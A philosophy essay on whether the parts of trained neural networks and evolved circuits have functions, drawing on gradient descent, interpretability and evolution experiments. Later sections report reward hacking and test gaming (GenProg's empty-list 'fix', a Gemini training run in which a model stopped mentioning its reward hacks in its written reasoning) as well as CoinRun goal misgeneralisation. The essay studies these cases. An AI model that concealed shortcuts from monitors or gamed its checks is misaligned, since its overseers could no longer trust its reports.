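A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations that depend on numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of a network that receives the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to the words "unhappy in its own". A training program measures how far the network's prediction was from the right next word, "way". It works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce this error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this with other texts an enormous number of times. Engineers call this method gradient descent.

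Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is 2, the right output is 6, and the error is the square of the difference between the network's output and the right one. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. Raising the weight would lower the error, so the program might raise it to 1.8, which reduces the error to about 5.8. The next increase is smaller, because the error now changes less steeply. It brings the weight to about 2.3 and the error to about 2.1. The weight gradually approaches 3, where the error is zero.

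No other network with a worse weight loses out to this one at any stage of training. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe the training program as checking whether small changes "would have made the score lower or higher", so the worse weights are only hypothetical. Plain zebras, by contrast, had to exist and get bitten before there could be selection for stripes. On what Buller calls the strong theory, a function requires actual rivals, so the weight in this example has no function.

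Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a form of artificial selection, in which weights that reduce error tend to stay. They think the main difference from natural selection is that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in a useful direction. They say this doesn't matter, because both processes provide a goal and a standard for what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally. They seem right that selection doesn't require randomness, since if a breeder could order useful mutations, competition among the resulting animals would still be selection. The lack of a population is a bigger difference. Having a goal doesn't make up for it, because a sculptor carving one block of marble also has a goal but isn't selecting among statues.

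Engineers select among whole networks to some extent: they often train several and keep the best, and they reuse designs that have worked before. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that such choices subject AI models to selection at least as much as other artefacts. This selection could give a function to a general feature of the design, but it gives less reason to assign one to an individual component, whose particular role usually emerges during training without anyone choosing it.

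### Synapses and rocks

Garson's generalised selected-effects theory defines a thing's function as the activity that helped it to reproduce, or just to last, better than other members of its population. Things that don't reproduce can therefore have functions. He designed the theory partly for synapses, the connections between neurons, which compete with each other during an animal's life, as they did in Wiesel and Hubel's kittens with one blind eye.

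The usual objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, but nobody thinks resisting waves is their function. Garson replies that the rocks don't form a population in his sense, because members of a population have to affect each other's chances of lasting. A hard rock lasts just as long whether its neighbours are hard or soft. The kittens' connections do affect each other, since the blind eye loses its connections only when those from the other eye are active.

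This is a good reply about an ordinary beach. On a rougher beach, where the waves roll the rocks together and the hard ones grind the soft ones to sand, the rocks do affect each other's chances of lasting. Garson would then have to accept that grinding is a function of the hard rocks, or add a condition, such as that the competitors belong to a larger system that uses them. That condition would bring in something like a causal role.

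### Do weights compete?

Individual weights are poor candidates for Garson's theory. Training changes the values of a network's weights but usually not their number, so none of them outlasts any others. But synapses also get stronger and weaker, so a gradual change in strength can't be enough to rule out selection. One could say that a weight has effectively disappeared when its value is close to zero.

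Many engineers make this happen with a procedure called weight decay. After each nudge, the program also multiplies every weight by a number slightly less than one. If that number is 0.999 and a weight makes no difference to the error, it falls to 37 percent of its original value after 1,000 steps and to less than 1 percent after 5,000. A weight that stays large does so because it keeps reducing the error. This explains the weight's presence by its effects, but the process resembles the ordinary beach, because a useless weight wears away regardless of what the other weights are doing.

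Larger components can compete, though. Suppose a simple network has to reproduce a signal and has two routes for doing so. Each route multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the network adds the results. Route A receives the signal at full strength and route B at half strength. Because the two weights in a route multiply each other, each grows at a rate proportional to the other's size. If they start out small, positive and equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its own size, much as a population does.

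The percentage depends on the shortfall, which is the share of the signal that the network isn't yet producing. The weights in A grow at a rate equal to the shortfall, and those in B at half that rate. Suppose weight decay shrinks them all at a rate of 10 percent. Each route stops growing when its growth and decay balance, which gives these results:

| Routes in the network | Share of the signal from A | Share of the signal from B | Shortfall |
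|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90% | none | 10% |
| B alone | none | 80% | 20% |
| A and B | 90% | none, in the end | 10% |

Route B would last indefinitely on its own. But once route A has reduced the shortfall to 10 percent, the weights in B grow at only 5 percent and shrink at 10 percent, so B disappears. Like the blind eye's connections, it disappears because it has a better competitor. On Garson's theory, reproducing the signal therefore seems to be a function of route A.

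Something similar may happen in real networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do modular addition, in which, as on a clock, five hours after nine is two. The network first memorised the answers in its training data, so it did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had developed a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there. The components that stored the memorised answers then disappeared.

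Here one network contained two ways of doing the same task, and one displaced the other. This is much closer to Garson's competing synapses than the single weight was. Training never measured how the network did on new sums, so the general method can't have displaced the other by getting those right. It probably did so because it could give the same answers with smaller weights, which weight decay favours. The frog's problem also arises again here, because we can describe the method as adding or as giving the right answers to the training sums, and both descriptions fit its past success equally well.

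Language models often contain components that can partly substitute for each other, so a useful component needn't have displaced competing ones. Under Garson's theory, therefore, only some components have functions, and researchers would have to study how a component developed to tell whether it has one.

### Functions without rivals

In Millikan's theory, new things get derived functions from whatever produces them, so a network's parts can have such functions without any competition inside the network. A training program can play the same role as the mechanism that produces a cuttlefish's skin patterns. Engineers copy training programs from earlier ones that worked, so these programs have the function of producing networks that make few errors, which they do by adjusting weights. The weights and the components they form then have the derived function of keeping errors low.

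This accounts easily for new components, but it also gives a function to components that do nothing useful, which training produces too. On this reading, they all have the function of reducing errors and fail to perform it, like the cuttlefish's white pattern on a black seabed. That is tolerable for an occasional failure, but it is odder to say that a component that never did anything has been malfunctioning since training began.

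Millikan's other condition, which requires copies, might be met after training. People download and copy models that work well. If a model spreads because one of its components is good at translation, the component in each new copy exists partly because earlier copies of it translated well. But people copy the whole file, so useless components spread with useful ones, like hitchhiking genes that never separate from their neighbours.

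In Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, functions can come from learning as well as from natural selection. On his view, an outcome can become a system's function if the system produces it reliably in varied circumstances and feedback has stabilised the behaviour that leads to it. If a child keeps throwing a ball in a certain way because earlier throws of that kind hit the target, hitting the target can become a function of the throw. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites Shea for the view that learning alone may be enough to give a system functions, even if training isn't selection.

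Shea's account fits gradient descent better than Garson's theory does, because the feedback it relies on can shape a component that has no rivals. It also keeps the idea that past effects help to explain how a thing is built, which distinguished the penicillin-resisting enzyme from Boorse's leaking hose. A weight has its current value because of the errors it contributed to. Shea's account does not require the comparison with competitors that Buller's strong theory does.

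*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can determine what a state represents only if other parts of the system already use that state in an organised way. A frog's signal means something because the tongue responds to it, but in an untrained network, no component makes organised use of what another produces. The paper accepts that theories like Millikan's work within an organised system and objects only to using them to explain how the organisation begins. This is a fair limit on what functions can explain, but it leaves open whether a component has a function by the end of training. Eyes and tongues also had to evolve together, and that doesn't prevent either from having a function now.

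### Functions concerning words and functions concerning the world

Philosophers who derive functions from training disagree about what those functions are. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's approach, which starts from how a signal's consumer uses it, to an algorithm that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, and the differences between lists can also be informative. For example, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "queen". For Mallory, the lists both describe the contexts in which words appear and direct what happens next. On this account, the list for "king" is about the word and its neighbours, not about kings.

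In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argues that language models such as GPT-3 can't understand human languages, because all their tasks are linguistic. He is more hopeful about chatbots, since some of their tasks concern the world outside language. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that, for Millikan, representation requires both a function and a way of performing it that involves the world, for instance through a mapping between the system's internal states and external ones. A function of that sort is arguably difficult to find, according to the paper, in training that only rewards predicting text.

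Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a function in the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Human workers rank several answers to the same question by standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness. Engineers use these rankings to train another network to predict how people would rank an answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so the model fails to perform its function when it gives a false answer. A model that had only learned to predict text would instead fail to perform its function when it got the next word wrong.

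The argument is stronger as a reply to the claim that training concerns only words than as an account of which function the further training confers. Raters can reward only what seems true to them, so most past successes may fit both "saying what is true" and "saying what raters think is true". Goldstein and Levinstein describe this stage of training, somewhat harshly, as teaching models to tell people what they want to hear.

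But even training a model to predict text may favour components that keep track of something else. In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this is most plausible where strict rules determine what can come next, as in a board game. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves, with no description of the rules or the board. If internal states that track the pieces improved its predictions, training could have favoured them both for tracking the pieces and for the better predictions that resulted. In Neander's antelope example, selection likewise favoured the new haemoglobin for taking up oxygen as well as for everything that followed from it.

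The kind of training may also affect what sort of functions a system has. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares supervised learning, which corrects each output against a given answer, with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for what they lead to. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to whether an output helps bring about something else.

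### What designers and users intend

A language model is also an artefact, and most artefacts get their functions in a simpler way. *Why functions are not special dispositions* describes accounts on which a screwdriver is for driving screws because someone made it with a plan for using it that way. On these accounts, the function depends on the plan, so examining the screwdriver alone won't reveal it. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed one such account, in which users have a role as well as designers. The designer plans how people could use the object and communicates the plan to them.

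Designers' intentions can't fully explain function, because people find new uses for things. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) reports this as a common criticism of accounts based on designers. People also seem to care less about a maker's purpose than such accounts suggest. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a theory of how people decide whether something is a mop, which predicts that the maker's purpose should matter very little once we know the object's physical structure. A bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick is a mop even if its maker wanted it for something else. However, someone could accept that an object is a mop but deny that mopping is its function.

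Designers' intentions can account well enough for the function of a whole AI system. Kelp and Simion argue in *Trustworthy AI* that such systems have functions, and that there are therefore facts about what they should do, just as there are for hearts. Intentions are harder to apply to the components that emerge from training, because nobody designed them, whereas a watchmaker knows what each gear is for. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, the philosopher Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no intention-based functions because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

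The conference paper answers that a component can get its function indirectly. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. Whatever a component does to help the system do that is the component's own deployment function, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming plates.

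This is very close to Kitcher's view that the screw that fell into the machine has a function because it contributes to the machine's purpose. Anyone who thinks the screw is only a lucky accident can say the same about the minerals, at least in the first batch of concrete. It is easier to say that the minerals in later batches have a function, because builders who saw that the concrete lasted would have repeated the recipe, so the minerals would have been there partly because of the plates.

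Deployment functions improve on Cummins's because they allow for malfunction without depending on how other components behave. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions and one of its components stops contributing to that, the component is failing at something it is supposed to do. People's purposes set the standard of success, and an analysis much like Cummins's identifies what each component contributes.

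But people's purposes can conflict. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse to write fraudulent emails, and a swindler finds a way to make it write them. Both meet the definition, since the company designed the system and the swindler uses it. A component that makes refusals more likely serves the company's purpose and hinders the swindler's. We could give the company's purpose priority, but then ordinary users who find good new uses for a chatbot would need separate treatment.

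### What happens when researchers disable a component

The conference paper also appeals to the practice of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks. They usually want to predict failures or make a model more useful, so they need to know what its components do now. Their simplest method is ablation, in which they switch off a component and measure how the network's performance changes. Craver's researchers test a description of a mechanism in the same way, by removing a part to find out what it contributes, which requires no knowledge of how the part got there.

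Researchers trained separate programs, known as probes, to read the state of the board from the Othello network's internal activity. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, and were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. But a probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the activity to match a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to fit that board. This is good evidence that the internal record of the board contributes to the network's capacity to predict legal moves.

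An ablation alone doesn't show what a component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from showing that the component makes a difference. For example, when neuroscientists suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird stops singing, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song soon recovers. The sudden silencing seems to have disrupted other regions as well. In language models, an ablation can also make a component's usual contribution look smaller than it is, because later components can partly compensate for the disabled one. To identify a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation it is thought to perform and then testing predictions that other explanations don't share.

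A causal-role theorist could accept all of this advice. Even when well designed, these experiments don't show why a component is there. Ablation would give the same results in two networks with identical weights, even if one had been trained and the other's weights had come from a random number generator.

Researchers could study a component's history, and they are better placed to do so than most biologists. They can save copies of a network throughout its training, much as Koschwanez and colleagues froze samples of their yeast, and they can retrain it under different conditions. To find out whether a component is there because it copies names, for example, they could repeat the training with texts in which copying names never helps and see whether a similar component still develops. Amundson and Lauder's doubts about discovering selected functions therefore apply much less to language models.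 Someone who wants to predict how a component will behave in unfamiliar circumstances may also have a practical reason to ask what training rewarded.

### One attention head

Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "When Anna and Tom got home, Tom gave the keys to". The likely next word is "Anna". Language models have components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Hu and colleagues mention a study by Kevin Wang and others, who found a group of heads that work together on sentences of this kind. One type of head in the group copies the missing name from earlier in the sentence.

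Suppose such a head developed through normal training, and disabling it makes the network worse at these sentences. We can ask whether copying names is the head's function, and whether it would still be the function in three other networks: one with identical weights that arose by chance, a copy used only for arithmetic, and a copy whose head is too damaged to copy names.

| Account | Trained network | Chance duplicate | Copy used only for arithmetic | Damaged copy |
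|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins's causal roles | yes, relative to the capacity to finish such sentences | yes | yes, relative to the same capacity | no |
| Garson's differential retention | yes, if copying names helped the head outlast rivals | no | yes | yes |
| Millikan's derived functions | yes, as its way of keeping errors low | no | yes | yes |
| Shea's stabilisation by feedback | yes, if feedback stabilised the copying | no | yes | yes |
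| Engineers' plans for each component | no | no | no | no |
| Deployment functions | yes, if it helps with what people use the network for | only once people use it for something that needs names | no | yes, if people still use the copy for such a purpose |

The historical accounts give the same answers in this table, but they differ about spare parts. Suppose the network also contains a backup head, which copies the name only when the main head isn't working. If the main head worked throughout training, the backup never reduced errors by copying names, so neither competition nor feedback can have kept it for that purpose. It would be an accidental by-product of something else. But some engineers train networks with dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. In that case the backup may have been useful many times during training, and standing in for the main head could be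 its function on both Garson's theory and Shea's. Disabling the main head in the finished network would reveal the backup either way, so researchers would have to look at the training to find out whether the backup was kept for that purpose or was a by-product.

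## An evolved circuit and a coin-seeking agent: selected functions nobody intended

Philosophers disagree about whether training a network counts as selection, but engineers can also breed machines by a method that clearly does. They test a population of designs and copy the best ones with random changes. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used this method to breed an electronic circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one, as he describes in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996).

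### Five thousand generations of circuits

Thompson used a chip made of small cells that software can rewire, each of which can combine signals from its neighbours and pass on the result. He used a block of 100 cells. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified what each cell did and where its signals went. The input was a square-wave tone of either 1 or 10 kilohertz, and the goal was a steady output of 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this would be impossible, because the circuit had no clock and each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 1-kilohertz tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

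He started with 50 random bit strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip and played it five 1 kilohertz tones and five 10 kilohertz tones, each half a second long, in random order. Apart from a small correction, the circuit's score was proportional to |V₁ − V₁₀|, where V₁ and V₁₀ are its average output voltages for the 1 and 10 kilohertz tones. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 places went to offspring, which had an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. Higher-ranked circuits were more likely to be parents.

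The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the process run to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks in all.

Even Buller's strong theory applies to this case, because the circuits inherited their settings and competed with actual rivals on the same chip. The final circuit's selected function was to respond differently to the two tones. Producing a high voltage for the lower tone was not part of that function, since the score did not depend on which tone produced the higher voltage. The best circuit at generation 1,100 produced a high voltage for the lower tone, but by generation 2,800 the best one produced a low voltage for it.

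### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then looked for cells that the circuit could do without. A program fixed the output of each cell in turn at a constant value, and undid the change if performance suffered. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no path of connections to the circuit's output, so they should not have affected it. Yet fixing one of them caused stray pulses in the output or made it change slightly late. Fixing another made the circuit work very badly. Two useful connections passed through that cell, but its own output was not used. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

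No designer planned what these cells do, so they have no function on a theory that requires a plan for each component. They still have deployment functions, because Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell the tones apart and the cells help it do that.

On the causal-role theory, a grey cell has a function if its influence helps explain how the circuit tells the tones apart. Holding a cell's output constant shows that the cell makes a difference, but Cummins also wanted an account of how, which Thompson could only guess at in 1996. Later tests indicated that the grey cells alter the delays of signals that travel next to them or through them, and that the rest of the circuit depends on those delays. This analysis is fairly interesting by Cummins's criteria, because adjusting a delay is much simpler than telling two tones apart.

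The selected-effects theory requires more than a contribution to the finished circuit. A cell's settings might have spread by hitchhiking with useful settings elsewhere in the string. But once the circuit depended on a cell, mutations that disrupted the cell would have lowered the score. With 49 offspring per generation and 2.7 changes in every 1,800 bits, mutation changed any one cell's 18 bits about 1.3 times per generation, or nearly 1,200 times in the last 900 generations. Many of those changes may have been harmless, but selection very probably maintained the cell at the bottom right for its influence on its neighbours, which gives it a function on the recent-history theory.

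The role of selection is less clear for the cells in the top left corner. Fixing some of them did so little harm that Thompson's automatic tests missed it, even though these tests were longer than those he used during evolution. Selection can act on differences too small for a single test to detect, but only weakly, so these cells may contribute to the circuit without selection having favoured them for it.

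It is also unclear how the circuit came to need any of the grey cells. A grey cell might have got its settings by chance, and the circuit around it might then have evolved to rely on the resulting delays. This would resemble Doolittle and Brunet's imaginary gene, which neutralised a poison before anything in the cell made it. Selection would have kept the grey cell for an effect that didn't originally help it spread.

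The circuit's history also affects what counts as a malfunction. During evolution, the chip stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 43°C its output was unsteady for one tone, and at 23.5°C it was unsteady for the other. On Millikan's approach, the circuit can fail at those temperatures without any of its cells being defective, because it is outside the conditions in which its ancestors succeeded.

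### Unintended means and unintended ends

Thompson's circuit did the job he wanted, but in a way no engineer had planned, which we can call an unintended means. An unintended end occurs when selection favours something for passing a test rather than for what the test was meant to measure.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a difference between "what we intended to select and what we actually selected for". One of their examples is GenProg, software that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. The more tests a changed program passes, the more offspring it tends to have. Researchers tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, and their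 tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The new code never sorted anything, so sorting can't explain its success. If the code left copies, their selected function is to produce output that passes the tests, and they perform it perfectly. If the search stopped as soon as this version appeared, the code left no copies, and most selected-effects theories would give it no function. On the causal-role theory, the code contributes to the program's capacity to pass the tests but not to any capacity to sort.

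Whether a system has an unintended means or an unintended end can depend on how we describe its job. Lehman and colleagues also discuss an experiment on simulated networks that had to eat food and avoid poison. The researchers changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that each network would have to learn which ones to eat. But food and poison always appeared alternately, and the successful networks alternated between eating and not eating, using hardly any information about the objects. If their job was to eat the right things, they did it by an unintended means. But the researchers wanted to study learning, and these networks succeeded without it. Once the researchers randomised the order, alternating no longer worked.

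The scoring in this experiment was reasonable, unlike the test that accepted an empty list. The mistake was in the networks' environment, which let a simple habit earn the same score as learning.

### Moving the coin

A coincidence of this kind also misled an agent trained by reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Levels vary widely, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

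When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, though it could still avoid enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but seems to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

An agent that runs to the end could be heading for the wall or simply going right. To find out which, the researchers replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through.

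| If the agent were pursuing | With the coin in a random place | With a wall it can pass through |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | it would head for the coin | it would head for the coin |
| The wall | it would head for the wall | it would stop at the wall or return to it |
| Movement to the right | it would head for the end | it would carry on through the wall |
| What the agent did | usually headed for the end | carried on through the wall in all 114 cases |

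The agent had two main parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward to expect. The actor kept going right, but the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall. In 950 images from the game, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Training with the same reward had therefore left the two parts relying on different substitutes for the coin.

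It is harder to say whether the agent responded to the coin at all. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, but an untrained program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent, because coins often lay in its path. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding enemies and getting stuck less often. They also saw the agent jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with one that could not see the coin, and found that theirs missed the coin somewhat less often, so a weak response to coins remains possible.

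Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. Other tasks may need more variety in training. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

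Armstrong and colleagues tried another remedy, in which an agent explored levels with moved coins but received no reward there. It formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward during training, one about the coin and one about the right-hand end. An agent that pursued both goals got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels, and when a person chose between the goals, the agent got it in 71.70 percent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a check on failures of this kind. Its badly performing agents still did well where the intended goal and its substitute coincided. Where the two differed, the agents scored well on the substitute, although training had never rewarded it separately.

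### Coins, going right, or neither

Thompson, Langosco and their colleagues don't apply philosophical theories of function to their results. Langosco and colleagues compare their agent with people, who often care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. But "the agent learned to go right" describes its behavior, and it doesn't follow that its parts are for going right.

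During training, the part of the network that makes the agent go right also brought it to the coin. Going right and reaching the coin were successive effects of that part, like those of the antelopes' haemoglobin. They always occurred together, but only reaching the coin earned the reward. An agent would have earned nothing by reaching the end of a level that had no coin, and the full reward by reaching a coin near the start. So if training counts as selection, there is a good sense in which it favoured going right because that led to coins.

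Philosophers can therefore disagree about this part much as they do about the frog. Someone who follows Millikan might say that the part's function is to get the agent to a coin, because its activity earned a reward only when the agent reached one. On this view, the part fails to perform its function when the agent runs past a coin, even though it isn't damaged. Someone who follows Neander might reply that training can't have favoured a response to coins that the network never had, so the part's function is to make the agent go right, which it still does when the agent misses the coin.

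As with the frog, the two answers conflict only if the part must have exactly one function. The experiments can't determine which function that would be, because they show what the agent responds to, not which effect in the chain should count as the function. A causal-role theorist can again let the answer depend on which capacity is being explained. The part contributes to the agent's capacity to finish levels and, in the training levels, also to its capacity to collect coins.

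In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, even the intended function is indeterminate until someone says what they wanted the agent to do. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line on the way. CoinRun's rules specify that coins earn rewards and walls don't, but nothing in the maze training settled whether a red line or a yellow gem would have earned one. The researchers say only that this is goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines.

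Engineers can reduce the indeterminacy by placing the coin randomly in some training levels. Suppose they do this in 2 percent of levels, and an agent that only goes right misses about 45 percent of those coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' untrained program did. The agent then loses the reward in about 0.9 percent of all levels. This loss is small, but it creates selection pressure to respond to the coin itself, and Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that a difference of roughly this size can be enough.

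### A penalty on written reasoning

An unintended end can also arise when a penalty applies to the wrong thing. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a model a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of reward hacks fell by 61 percent, but the share of its hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

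Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any model Google released. Features of the model's answers that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common. If the shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate.

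That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. It suggests that training favoured leaving them out because this avoided the penalty, which would make the omission more than a by-product of some other change. But these figures describe only the model's behaviour. Nobody has identified a component that keeps shortcuts out of the written reasoning, so we can't yet say that any component has this function.

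Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a model's traits more common. Such measurements could help researchers distinguish traits that training favours for their own effects from traits that spread along with them. Researchers would still have to find the components responsible for these traits before assigning functions inside the network.

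### Doing the selected job and failing the intended one

A part's selected function can differ from its intended one even if engineers' scoring of the system is perfect, because people may later use the system for something else. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*Embers of autoregression*, 2024) studied this possibility in language models, which spend most of their training predicting the next word. They compare the models to human backs, which are prone to pain partly because our ancestors' bodies evolved for walking on four legs.

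In one experiment, the older model GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It was right 51 percent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding rule is the same for both. McCoy and colleagues had predicted such a difference from how the models learn. Unlike Thompson and Langosco, they call their approach "teleological", though they apply it to whole models and don't discuss what gives a component its function.

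Suppose one component of such a model makes probable words more likely to appear in its answers. If training kept the component because this improved the model's predictions, the component is working properly when it turns an unusual hidden message into a more ordinary one, even though the person who wanted the message decoded gets the wrong text. An engineer would find no damage to repair, because the component is still in the state training left it in.

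Damage could even make the CoinRun agent better at what its designers wanted. A fault might, for example, make it turn back halfway through each level and so pick up more of the moved coins. The faulty part would still be malfunctioning if its selected function was to make the agent go right.
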